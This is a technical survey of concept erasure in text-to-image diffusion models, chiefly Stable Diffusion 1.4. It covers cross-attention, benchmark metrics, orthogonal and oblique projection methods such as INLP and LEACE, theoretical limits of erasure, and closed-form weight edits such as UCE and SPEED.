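# Concept erasure from diffusion and multimodal models by orthogonal projection: coupled neurons and the limits of the method

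## How text-to-image models use a concept, and what erasing it means

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train these models on huge collections of captioned images from the web, and the models learn whatever those collections contain, including nudity, gore and the styles of particular artists. Concept erasure is the attempt to remove one of these concepts after training. Researchers change the trained model, or the vectors it computes while running, so that it no longer produces the chosen concept (the target concept), and they try to leave the rest of its output unchanged. Unwanted change to other concepts is called collateral damage.

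One family of erasure methods assumes that a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of several hundred dimensions inside the model, and uses linear algebra to remove what lies along that direction. These methods mainly use orthogonal projection, which splits a vector into a part inside a chosen subspace and a part at right angles to it, and keeps one of the two. *OrthoEraser* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used projection to steer an edit away from harmless features that removing nudity would otherwise disturb. Judging such a method requires knowing where the model represents a concept and how researchers establish that it is gone. Most of these researchers work on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022.

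### One prompt through Stable Diffusion 1.4

Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022) uses the example prompt "a photograph of an astronaut riding a horse". A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pads the list to 77 positions. The text encoder then turns each position into a vector of 768 numbers, and these vectors guide image generation. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which also covers version 1.4, names the encoder as CLIP ViT-L/14, a network that OpenAI had already trained to match captions with images. Stable Diffusion's developers kept the encoder fixed and passed on all its vectors instead of a single summary vector. The encoder also mixes information between positions, so in "a naked woman" the vector at "woman" carries some information about "naked". Deleting only the vector at "naked" would therefore not be enough to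 erase the concept.

The picture begins as random noise. To save computation, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole process out of pixels and into a compressed grid. In Stable Diffusion an autoencoder squeezes a 512×512 colour image into 64×64 cells of four numbers each, 48 times fewer numbers in all. The denoiser, a network of the U-Net type, works on that grid. Its training minimises

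E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε is noise that the developers mixed into a compressed training image, z_t is the noisy result at step t, c stands for the caption's text vectors, and ε_θ is the denoiser's guess at the noise. To generate, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise in it, subtracts part of the prediction, and repeats this about 50 times. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into the final image.

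The text enters the denoiser through its cross-attention layers, which *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) places at grid sizes of 64, 32, 16 and 8. Each layer has three learned matrices. One turns the features φ(z_t) at every image location into a query; the other two turn every text vector into a key and a value:

Q = W_Q φ(z_t),  K = W_K c,  V = W_V c

output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The layer multiplies each location's query with the keys of all 77 tokens to get scores. The length of a key, d, is used only to keep these scores in a sensible range. The softmax converts them into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the weighted average of the values. A token's key therefore determines where in the picture it acts, and its value determines what it contributes there. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) plots these weights for Imagen, a similar model from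 Google, with a separate map over the image for each word of the prompt. Keys and values are linear in the text vector, which is useful for erasure. If someone removes a direction from c, or alters W_K and W_V to send that direction to zero, the denoiser receives nothing along it.

Classifier-free guidance strengthens the text's influence. At every step, the model runs the denoiser twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then subtracts the empty-prompt prediction from the prompted one, multiplies the difference by 7.5, and adds the result to the empty-prompt prediction.

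### Where an edit can act

The earliest place to erase a concept is inside the text encoder. In *A Single Neuron Works*, He, Weng and colleagues (2025) subtract a vector from the activations of the encoder's ninth block. They find that vector with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They prefer the text encoder because an edit there stops the concept before it reaches the image generator, does not depend on the random starting noise, and involves smaller vectors. Shi and colleagues intervene one layer later for their main results. The drawback of editing the encoder is that every cross-attention layer uses its output at every denoising step, so a careless edit affects all of them.

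Other methods rewrite the cross-attention matrices. UCE, on which several later methods build, uses a formula to compute new versions of W_K and W_V so that the vector for "nudity" produces the keys and values that empty text produced before the edit. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends UCE into RECE, which repeats the edit for other vectors that still evoke the concept and takes about three seconds. ESD and CA go further and fine-tune the denoiser's weights. ESD trains the model away from the target concept, while CA trains it to treat the target as a broader, harmless concept. According to Gong and colleagues, such fine-tuning takes thousands of steps.

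The last place to intervene is the sampling process. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) leaves all weights unchanged and adds a third prediction at each step, made from a list of unwanted terms such as "violence" and "nudity". Where the prompt's prediction comes too close to this third one, the method steers the image away from the unwanted terms. Schramowski and colleagues recommend waiting at least five steps before starting the correction, so that the composition can form first. Whether this counts as erasure is partly a matter of taste. Gong and colleagues class it as a different kind of safeguard, while He and colleagues class it as an erasure method that works at run time.

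That disagreement matters in practice because a changed weight is saved in the model file, whereas anyone running the model can delete the code that applies a correction at run time. In this respect, the activation edits of He and of Shi are closer to Safe Latent Diffusion than to RECE.

### Erasure, filtering and retraining

A filter blocks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Stable Diffusion ships with an output filter, the safety checker. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-4 Model Card*, it compares each finished image with a hidden list of unsafe concepts in CLIP's vector space. On lexica.art, a public site with an image generator, Schramowski and colleagues tried prompts whose images the checker normally withholds and got the images without any apparent restriction. A prompt filter based on a list of bad words would have missed nearly all the prompts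 that the same team collected for their tendency to produce objectionable pictures, since a toxicity classifier flagged only 1.5% of them.

Retraining on cleaned data addresses the cause, but it takes a lot of computation and does not work completely. CompVis reports 150,000 GPU hours for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Gong and colleagues ran a nudity detector on images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose developers had filtered the training set, and found 485 exposed body parts, compared with 646 for version 1.4 on the same prompts. One likely reason is that the text encoder was trained separately on unfiltered data, as Schramowski and colleagues observe of version 2.0. They also argue against removing all such material from the data, because a model that has never learned a concept cannot use its own knowledge to steer away from it.

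Concept erasure is meant to take less compute than retraining and, when it changes the model's weights, to be harder to switch off than a filter. It must remove the target concept, even for prompts that never name it, while preserving other concepts, including closely related ones. It must also make the target hard to bring back, which removal alone does not guarantee. After UCE's edit, the prompt "nudity" produced landscapes and unrelated scenes, but Gong and colleagues calculated a substitute text vector that made the same model draw nude figures again.

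### How researchers measure erasure, and what the measures miss

**I2P.** Most papers draw their test prompts from Inappropriate Image Prompts, which Schramowski and colleagues built from real users' requests. They searched lexica.art with 26 keywords covering seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity), took up to 250 prompts for each keyword, and had 4,703 left after removing duplicates. Erasure studies mostly use the 931 prompts tagged "sexual" and the 756 tagged "violence". The search ranked images by their similarity to the keyword, so a prompt in the set may well be harmless. He and colleagues found that even the unedited model produces a detected nude for only 17.8% of the nudity prompts. *PromptGuard* lists mislabelled categories among its reasons for re-sorting the set, and *PromptGuard* (2025) leaves out the sexual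 prompts because of their low quality. He and colleagues also took part of the training text for their sparse autoencoder from I2P, then tested it on the same set.

NudeNet is an image detector that marks exposed body parts. The usual score adds up its detections over eight categories: female and male breasts, female and male genitalia, buttocks, feet, belly and armpits. Stable Diffusion 1.4's score of 646 is the number of body parts detected in 4,703 images, one for each prompt. Of these detections, 342 are feet, bellies and armpits, which also appear in ordinary beach photographs. Excluding them lowers the baseline to 304. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia as inappropriate.

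The total also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. Gong and colleagues set it at 0.6. He and colleagues do the same for ordinary prompts but use 0.45 for adversarial ones. Even at equal thresholds, the numbers can disagree. For the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, Gong and colleagues report 354 detections, 5 of them female genitalia. He and colleagues report 212, of which 72 are female genitalia, compared with 21 for the unedited model. At least one paper has an error in its run or its table. A low count by itself also proves little, because a model that generates a landscape for every prompt would score zero.

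**Attack success rate** is the share of test attempts in which an erased model still produces the target concept, as judged by a detector. Papers report it for ordinary I2P prompts as well as for deliberate attacks. For violence, the detector is Q16, a classifier of inappropriate images that tends to flag harmless ones. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that its false positive rate was about the same as the rate that remained under their strongest setting, which was 14% for violence. Later papers report violence scores close to that: 14.2% for RECE, 15.6% for OrthoEraser and 17.7% for He and colleagues' method. The protocols are not identical, but the classifier's mistakes may account for much of the difference between these methods.

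He and colleagues test deliberate attacks with two fixed lists of prompts, 151 from a tool called P4D and 79 from one called Ring-A-Bell. With 79 prompts, a single success changes the success rate by more than a percentage point. Any prompt that succeeds reveals a weakness in the defence, but a defence that blocks every prompt on a fixed list could still fail against someone who adapts the attack to it.

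**CLIP score.** To check that other concepts survive, researchers generate images from the captions of MS COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and measure how well each image fits its caption. CLIP turns both into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them, usually multiplied by 100. In He and colleagues' table, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 31.34 and the erased models score between 29.32 and 31.21, a narrow range. An edit can change the face, background and lighting with little effect on the score, provided the caption still fits. The concepts most at risk from erasing nudity, such as swimwear and classical sculpture, also rarely appear in COCO captions, so an average over thousands of everyday scenes would hide their loss.

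**FID.** The Fréchet Inception Distance compares two sets of images. An image-recognition network, InceptionV3, turns every image into a feature vector, and the distance follows from the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower FID means that two sets of images are more alike. When the edited model's images are compared with real photographs, FID measures realism, and the unedited Stable Diffusion scores 14.43 in Schramowski and colleagues' test. When they are compared with the original model's images, FID measures how far the edit has shifted the output, and an edit that changed nothing would score zero. A method can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

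Gong and colleagues and He and colleagues both state that they use the second version, on COCO captions. Their results do not resemble each other:

| Method | Detections, Gong and colleagues | Detections, He and colleagues | FID, Gong and colleagues | FID, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 186 | 186 | 1.82 | 22.87 |
| SLD (medium) | 354 | 212 | 2.60 | 19.53 |
| RECE | 66 | 66 | 2.82 | 18.25 |
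| ESD | 121 | 121 | 3.73 | 16.88 |
| CA | 95 | 95 | 7.87 | 21.55 |

He and colleagues computed FID on 3,000 images, and small samples raise the estimate. That might explain why their values are higher overall, but it hardly explains why UCE ranks best in one column and worst in the other. FID values are safe to compare only when one team produced them all in the same set-up. They are also a poor guide to what people like. Safe Latent Diffusion's FID against photographs rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at its strongest setting, yet about 63% of judgements in a user study rated its images as good as the original's or better.

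### Why a 2022 model is still the test bed

He and colleagues say they use Stable Diffusion 1.4 for consistency and fair comparison, and *PromptGuard* cites previous work as its reason. Using the same model lets researchers compare new results with earlier ones. The model also suits erasure research because its weights are public, it runs on a graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory, its unfiltered training data left many concepts to erase, and the I2P prompts come from its users. Shi and colleagues still ran their main experiments on it in March 2026, with short additional tests on three other models.

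Newer systems differ in the very parts that these methods edit. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes a successor with a denoiser three times as large and a second text encoder. If only one encoder is edited, the other can still carry the concept, and a layer or dictionary entry located in version 1.4 has no counterpart at the same position in SDXL. FLUX.1 Dev, one of Shi and colleagues' additional models, generates images by a different procedure, flow matching. The results on version 1.4 are good evidence about whether a mechanism can work at all, but applying it to a system in use today would require locating the concept again, repeating the edit and measuring the damage again.

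## What projecting a direction away does and does not remove

Suppose that a vector h inside the model carries the target concept along a direction v, and that v has length one. The dot product v·h measures how far h extends along v. Call this number the reading along v. Multiplying the reading by v gives the part of h that lies along v, and subtracting that part leaves a remainder at right angles to v:

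h′ = h − (v·h)v

After the projection, the component of h along v is v·h − (v·h)(v·v), which is zero for every h because v·v = 1, so projecting a second time changes nothing.

A concept may need several directions. Researchers then collect them as the columns of a matrix Q and remove the whole subspace that the columns span:

h′ = (I − QQᵀ)h

I is the identity matrix, Qᵀh lists the readings, and multiplying by Q turns them back into a vector. The columns of Q must be orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. If two columns overlapped, the formula would subtract their common part twice. The edited vector has as many numbers as before, but it can no longer vary within the removed subspace. The projection removes the target and anything else the model stored there.

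### How researchers estimate the direction

The formula is exact for a given v, but researchers have to estimate v from examples. The simplest estimate, the difference of means, is the average vector of prompts that contain the concept minus the average vector of prompts that do not, scaled to length one.

Singular vectors are useful when examples come in matched pairs. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) took differences between gendered word pairs, such as "he" minus "she", and computed the main directions of these differences. If the differences form the rows of a matrix, a singular value decomposition returns such directions in order of importance. They are already at right angles, so the first few can serve as Q.

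A linear classifier gives another estimate of the direction. It scores a vector h as w·h + b and classifies it by the sign of the score, so the estimate is the weight vector w divided by its length.

These estimates usually differ. A difference of means includes anything that tends to appear with the concept in the examples. If the nude prompts mention paintings more often than the clothed ones, part of the estimated direction represents paintings. A classifier gives less weight to directions in which both groups vary widely, because those directions separate the groups poorly.

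### Two opposite uses of projection

So far the projection has acted on the activation, and v has belonged to the target. This guarantees a reading of zero along v but does nothing to protect other concepts. Projection can also act on the edit itself. Let e be the vector that researchers plan to add to h, for example −(v·h)v. They collect the directions of concepts that must survive in an orthonormal basis K, whose span is the protected subspace, and remove from the edit whatever lies in that subspace:

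e′ = (I − KKᵀ)e

Since Kᵀe′ = 0, adding e′ to h does not change any reading in the protected subspace. However, the edit is no longer guaranteed to remove the target completely. If v overlaps the protected subspace, the projection cancels part of the edit, and some of the target remains. OrthoEraser projects its edit in this way.

Projection onto a null space can be used to remove a concept or to protect other concepts, and the two uses are easy to confuse. The null space of a matrix is the set of directions it sends to zero. Ravfogel and colleagues remove a concept by projecting activations onto the null space of a classifier that detects it. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) restricts a change in the model's weights to the null space of the concepts to be kept. "Orthogonal" can also refer to rotation. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for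 Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rotates weight matrices, which preserves all lengths and angles and deletes no dimension.

### Superposition and the damage to neighbouring concepts

If all concept directions were at right angles, removing one would leave the readings along the others unchanged. But a space of 768 dimensions, the size of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors, has room for only 768 such directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data could store more features than they had dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works as long as few features are active at once, because the overlaps then rarely cause errors. Common features tend to be represented better than rare ones; in the toy networks of *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), they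 tended to have longer vectors.

Crowding alone forces only small overlaps between directions. For 10,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the Welch bound guarantees that some pair has a cosine of at least 0.035 in absolute value. Much larger overlaps probably reflect what two concepts have in common. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) measures how close the activations of related concepts lie in Stable Diffusion 1.4. It counts a "horse" activation as shared if it is at least as close to an activation for a related concept, such as "donkey" or "mare", as "horse" activations typically are to one another. By this measure, 81% of "horse" activations and 27% of "castle" activations are shared. Distances between activations are not the same as angles between directions, but they give some idea of how uneven the crowding is.

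To see how overlap affects projection, suppose that in two dimensions the target has direction v = (1, 0) and a harmless concept has direction u = (0.6, 0.8). These unit vectors have a dot product of 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53 degrees. A prompt that contains two units of the target and three of the harmless concept has the vector h = 2v + 3u = (3.8, 2.4).

| | Vector | Reading along v | Reading along u |
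|---|---|---|---|
| Original h | (3.8, 2.4) | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| After removing v completely | (0, 2.4) | 0 | 1.92 |
| Harmless part alone, 3u | (1.8, 2.4) | 1.8 | 3 |

Removing v lowers the reading along u from 4.2 to 1.92. The target contributed 1.2 of the original 4.2, and that part should be removed. The harmless concept contributed the other 3, so the fall from 3 to 1.92, a loss of 36%, is collateral damage. In general, full removal takes away a fraction (u·v)² of the harmless concept's own reading, so concepts close to the target lose the most. At an overlap of 0.035, the loss is about a tenth of one per cent, so the damage to any single unrelated concept is negligible.

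In the table, the damage occurs because the projection subtracted 3.8v from a vector that contained only 2v. The other 1.8 came from u. Subtracting only 2v would leave 3u intact, but this requires knowing the true amounts. Sparse autoencoders are attractive for erasure partly because they provide estimates of these amounts. The remaining reading of 1.8 along v need not be a problem, because the same prompt without the target would also produce it.

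### What linear guardedness guarantees

Ravfogel and colleagues developed iterative null-space projection (INLP) to edit a set of vectors so that no linear classifier could predict a chosen attribute from them better than by always guessing the most common answer. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, then projects all the vectors onto the classifier's null space, which makes that classifier useless. It repeats both steps with a new classifier on the projected vectors until no linear classifier does better than that guess.

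Ravfogel and colleagues tested iterative nullspace projection (INLP) on GloVe vectors for the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral words. Before projection, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about chance level. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions.

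Later work suggests that the large number was mostly a product of the method. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, a property they call linear guardedness, exactly when every class has the same average vector. For the usual convex loss functions, a classifier's average loss over a class is at least the loss of its average prediction (Jensen's inequality), and a linear classifier's average prediction is its prediction for the average vector. So if all the class averages coincide, the classifier cannot beat one that makes that same prediction for every input. If the averages differ, some linear classifier can exploit the difference.

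For a yes-or-no concept, the edit has to send only one vector to zero, the difference of means δ. A classifier's weight vector usually points elsewhere. Suppose that δ = (1, 0) and that the classifier's weights, scaled to length one, are (0.8, 0.6). Projecting the weights away turns δ into (0.36, −0.48), which still has 60% of its original length, so another classifier can still detect the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that one projection along the difference of means guarded gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less. The gap widens for concepts with more classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing them, whereas their own method removed 17.

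That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the class averages equal while moving the vectors as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no concept its formula reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

where μ is the average of all vectors and Σ is their covariance matrix. LEACE subtracts along the difference of means, but it takes the amount from Σ⁻¹δ, which is the direction of a least-squares classifier's weights. An orthogonal projection would use δ for both. LEACE is therefore an oblique projection: it removes δ without moving vectors onto the subspace at right angles to it. Ravfogel and colleagues had preferred orthogonal projection because it takes each vector to the nearest point of a chosen subspace. Belrose and colleagues point out that guardedness specifies only which direction must vanish, so nothing requires the edited vectors to end up in that particular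 subspace.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose the amounts of v and u vary independently across prompts and average zero. Then Σ⁻¹δ points along (1, −0.75), which is orthogonal to u, and the dot product of that vector with h is 3.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 2. LEACE subtracts exactly 2v and leaves 3u untouched. This result depends on having only two features in two dimensions. When features outnumber dimensions, a single direction that detects v generally cannot be orthogonal to all the harmless features, so LEACE damages some of them. It also damages u if u and v tend to occur together, because u then contributes to the difference of means.

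### Why later layers may still recover the concept

Two groups of vectors can have the same average but different distributions. Suppose that along a direction that the projection leaves unchanged, half of the target prompts have the value −2 and half have +2, while all other prompts have the value 0. Both averages are zero, so this direction doesn't help a linear classifier. The absolute value, however, identifies the target every time. A network layer can compute it with two ReLU units because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU keeps positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero.

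Real vectors contain patterns of this kind. After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 49.3%, a network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the same word vectors with 85.0% accuracy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a similar gap in modern image encoders. They used LEACE to erase attributes from CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and MAE representations of face photographs. They measured recovery by AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, which is 0.5 by chance. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, but the mathematics guarantees that result, so it is not evidence of protection on other data. On new images, linear classifiers scored 0.538 to 0.554 and small nonlinear networks scored 0.863 to 0.903.

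A linear layer followed by a softmax can be enough to leak the concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that when such a classifier chooses among more than two classes, its predictions can reveal much of a concept, and in the worst case all of it, even if no such classifier could recover the concept directly. Cross-attention also applies a softmax to scores that depend linearly on the text vectors. If the edit is made inside the text encoder, the result passes through further nonlinear layers before it reaches the denoiser.

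These results do not prove that an image generator will use the information that remains after projection. In the tests on faces and words, researchers used correct labels to train new classifiers on the edited vectors. The denoiser learned from unedited vectors, and its fixed layers may not respond to the concept in its new form. Nonlinear erasure may also be unnecessary, according to Belrose and colleagues, because networks seem to encode many features linearly.

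One of the LEACE experiments suggests caution if the later layers can change. The researchers erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies and had a linear classifier predict each person's profession. A measure of the gap between men and women in correctly recognised professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but rose to 0.158 when they refitted the classifier to the erased vectors. A likely explanation is that LEACE balances gender only over the whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that an attribute hidden in a full dataset may still be recoverable within a subset, such as nurses.

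Belrose and colleagues also erased parts of speech from every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last, fitting each edit to activations that the earlier edits had changed. LLaMA 7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older linear method, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24. The later layers evidently depend on linearly encoded information, and the choice of linear edit strongly affects the damage. However, parts of speech are central to language, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effects of erasing a narrow concept such as nudity.

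### Limits on perfect erasure

To defeat every possible classifier, an erased vector must be statistically independent of the concept. Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, calculated how much other information can survive this. Let X be the original vector, Y its erased version and A the concept. Perfect erasure means that the mutual information I(Y;A), the number of bits that Y reveals about A, is zero. It follows that

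I(Y;X) = I(Y;X|A) ≤ H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the uncertainty about X that remains for someone who knows A. The bound looks generous, since for a yes-or-no concept it allows a loss of one bit or less. Reaching it is harder. Chowdhury and colleagues assume a finite set of possible vectors, none of which occurs both with and without the concept. According to *MUtE* (2026), their optimal solution further requires the vectors of different classes to match in number and, apart from their order, in distribution. Even then, an erased vector could retain all the permitted information in an arrangement that a fixed denoiser cannot use.

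*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) gives conditions under which a trained network erases a concept perfectly. An encoder produces the erased vector, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the original from that vector and the concept's label. If the reconstruction is perfect and the erased vector is independent of the concept, no classifier can recover the concept from the vector, and the vector keeps everything else. Training may fail to reach either condition. The proof also assumes that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the concept. When the two are entangled, as nudity surely is with bare skin and life drawing, some of the information worth keeping also reveals the concept, so no method can fully erase the concept and keep all of that information.

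He, Li and colleagues measured this conflict in chest X-rays. They wanted vectors that could be used to diagnose a collapsed lung but not to detect a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. A useful diagnostic score is therefore higher on average when a tube is present, but linear guardedness requires the averages to be equal. After LEACE, the AUROC of a linear diagnostic classifier fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771. Equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis raised the diagnostic AUROC to 0.865 and left the AUROC for detecting the tube about the same, at 0.767. The analogous mistake in an image generator would be to erase everything that correlates with nudity, which would damage images of swimwear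 and sculpture without necessarily hiding nudity from nonlinear layers.

Nonlinear erasure methods make the concept harder to recover but also remove other information. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still uses a projection, called LEOPARD, and reports that recovery becomes steadily harder as the projection keeps fewer dimensions. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the concept gradually to track the loss of useful information. They found that representations from more capable models, which separate concepts better, lose less. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attack without destroying useful content, unless researchers know in detail how the data were generated. They note that in the worst case the concept could be present in a form as hard to decode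 as an encrypted message.

Wang and colleagues derive a limit for diffusion models in particular. Let κ be the share of the target's activation region that other concepts also occupy, ε the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target, and L a bound on how fast that probability can change as activations move. Their theorem states that the average change to the activations of other concepts is at least

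γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

If harmless prompts produce any activations in the target's region, no edit can both erase the target perfectly and preserve the harmless concepts perfectly. This result covers nonlinear edits as well as projections. Most of it follows from the assumption that successful erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance, including those that harmless prompts produce. Wang and colleagues support this assumption with measurements, but the result might not apply to an edit that could use information outside the measured layer to distinguish a donkey from a horse.

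## Projection applied to the model's weights

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt reaches the denoiser only through the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, which act linearly on the text vectors. Changing such a matrix W can therefore alter what the denoiser receives for "Snoopy" without, in principle, changing what it receives for "Mickey Mouse". Most of the methods described here compute the new matrix from a formula, which takes seconds, whereas fine-tuning takes minutes or hours.

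In all of them, c is the target's text vector, and c\* is the text vector of a substitute concept that should appear in the target's place. C₁ has the text vectors of several targets as its columns, C\* has those of their substitutes, and C₀ has those of the retained concepts. Δ is the change to W, so the edited matrix is W + Δ.

### Replacing a concept by least squares

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, chooses the Δ that minimises

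α‖(W + Δ)C₁ − WC\*‖² + β‖ΔC₀‖²

The first term is small when the edited matrix gives each target the output that the original matrix gave its substitute. The second penalises any change to the retained concepts, and the weights α and β set the balance. When *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) applies UCE to objects, the substitute is the empty prompt. A related concept is another option, such as "dog" for "Snoopy". Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

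Δ = αW(C\* − C₁)C₁ᵀ(αC₁C₁ᵀ + βC₀C₀ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

The term λI, a multiple of the identity matrix, guarantees that the inverse exists. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed UCE at 1.5 seconds to erase 10 celebrities and 2.1 seconds to erase 100.

The penalty discourages damage to the retained concepts but does not rule it out. For a single target, Zhang and colleagues write the change in a retained concept p as

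Δp = W(c\* − c) · (cᵀN⁻¹p)

where N is the matrix that the formula inverts, with α and β set to one. The vector W(c\* − c) is the step that turns the target's output into the substitute's. UCE adds a multiple of that same step to the output of every retained concept, and the number cᵀN⁻¹p determines how large the multiple is. If Snoopy becomes a dog, a retained cartoon character that overlaps with Snoopy becomes slightly more doglike.

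In the earlier example of overlap, the target is c = (1, 0) and the retained concept is p = (0.6, 0.8). With λ = 0, UCE moves the target all the way to its substitute and leaves p unchanged. With λ = 0.5, it moves the target only 60% of the way and shifts p by 16% of the full step. If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, some Δ satisfies every constraint exactly, so overlap alone does not force an error. The error comes from λ and from lists with too many concepts, or concepts too similar, for a 768-dimensional space.

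With several targets, the disturbance of p is the sum of one step for each target. If every target has the same substitute, as when all the erased celebrities become "celebrity", the steps are likely to point in similar directions and add up. Li and colleagues offer a proof that UCE's error on the retained concepts always exceeds some positive number. The proof does not show that the error grows with the number of targets, and its conclusion cannot hold in general, because the formula gives an error of exactly zero when every retained vector is orthogonal to every target.

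The measurements are more convincing. Li and colleagues erased one cartoon character and then three, and compared images of Pikachu, a retained character, before and after each edit. With UCE, the FID between the two sets rose from 19.06 to 29.20. In a larger test they erased up to 100 celebrities and ran a celebrity detector on portraits of the erased people and of 100 others. Sun and colleagues repeated this test and also saw UCE deteriorate, but in a different way:

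| Celebrities erased with UCE | Erased people recognised, Li and colleagues | Others recognised, Li and colleagues | Erased people recognised, Sun and colleagues | Others recognised, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 71.2% | 2.5% | 90.9% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 38.9% | 88.3% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 20.9% | 58.7% | 76.8% |

In Li and colleagues' runs, UCE erased all the targeted people but ruined the model. After 100 erasures, the CLIP score on everyday captions had fallen from 26.53 to 13.49, so the images had little to do with their captions. In Sun and colleagues' runs, the model stayed usable but still generated most of the people UCE was meant to erase. Different settings of α and β could explain this contrast, since a heavy penalty protects the retained concepts at the expense of erasure. In both cases, the trade-off between erasing targets and preserving the model gets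 worse as the number of targets grows.

RECE's repeated edits strengthen the erasure but also disturb retained concepts more. When Li and colleagues erased Snoopy, the CLIP score for Snoopy prompts fell from 28.51 in the original model to 23.19 with UCE and 18.38 with RECE. The FID for Hello Kitty, a retained character, was 27.86 with UCE and 32.35 with RECE.

### Confining the change to a null space

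Instead of penalising changes to the retained concepts, SPEED forbids them. It restricts Δ to the null space of the retained vectors, so that Δ multiplied by any of them is zero. To find this null space, Li and colleagues multiply C₀ by its own transpose and compute a singular value decomposition of the result, a 768×768 matrix:

C₀C₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ

The size of each singular value in Λ reflects how strongly the retained concepts use the corresponding direction in U. Directions with a singular value of zero are free. Li and colleagues collect them in a matrix Û, form the projector P = ÛÛᵀ, and use ΔP as the change. Since PC₀ = 0, the retained outputs stay exactly as they were. The objective then needs no penalty for disturbing them:

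‖(W + ΔP)C₁ − WC\*‖² + ‖ΔP‖²

The last term keeps the change small. In the two-dimensional example, with the same weight of 0.5 on that term, the target moves 56% of the way to its substitute and the retained concept does not move. With UCE, the target moved 60% of the way and the retained concept moved 16%, so fully protecting the retained concept here reduces the target's movement by only four percentage points.

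Every independent retained concept uses up a direction, so a long list of them leaves few or no free directions. Earlier null-space methods, developed for language models, dealt with this by treating directions with small but non-zero singular values as free, which makes the protection approximate. Li and colleagues found that this approximation degrades the retained concepts as the list grows, and added three refinements.

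One refinement filters the retained concepts. Li and colleagues compute the change that UCE would make without any protection, measure how far it would move each concept, and protect only those that would move more than average. They leave the others unprotected on the assumption that the edit would hardly affect them. Another refinement adds noisy variants of the concepts that passed the filter. Random noise would produce meaningless vectors and use up directions needlessly, so they restrict the noise to directions to which W responds weakly. A variant then differs from the original as a text vector but gives the denoiser nearly the same input. They also require Δ to leave two vectors exactly unchanged because generation always depends on them: the marker that opens every prompt and the empty prompt that classifier-free guidance uses.

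With these two vectors in a matrix C₂, the solution is still a formula:

ΔP = W(C\* − C₁)C₁ᵀPQM

M = (C₁C₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,  Q = I − MC₂(C₂ᵀPMC₂)⁻¹C₂ᵀP

M comes from the least-squares problem, and Q removes whatever would affect the two fixed vectors.

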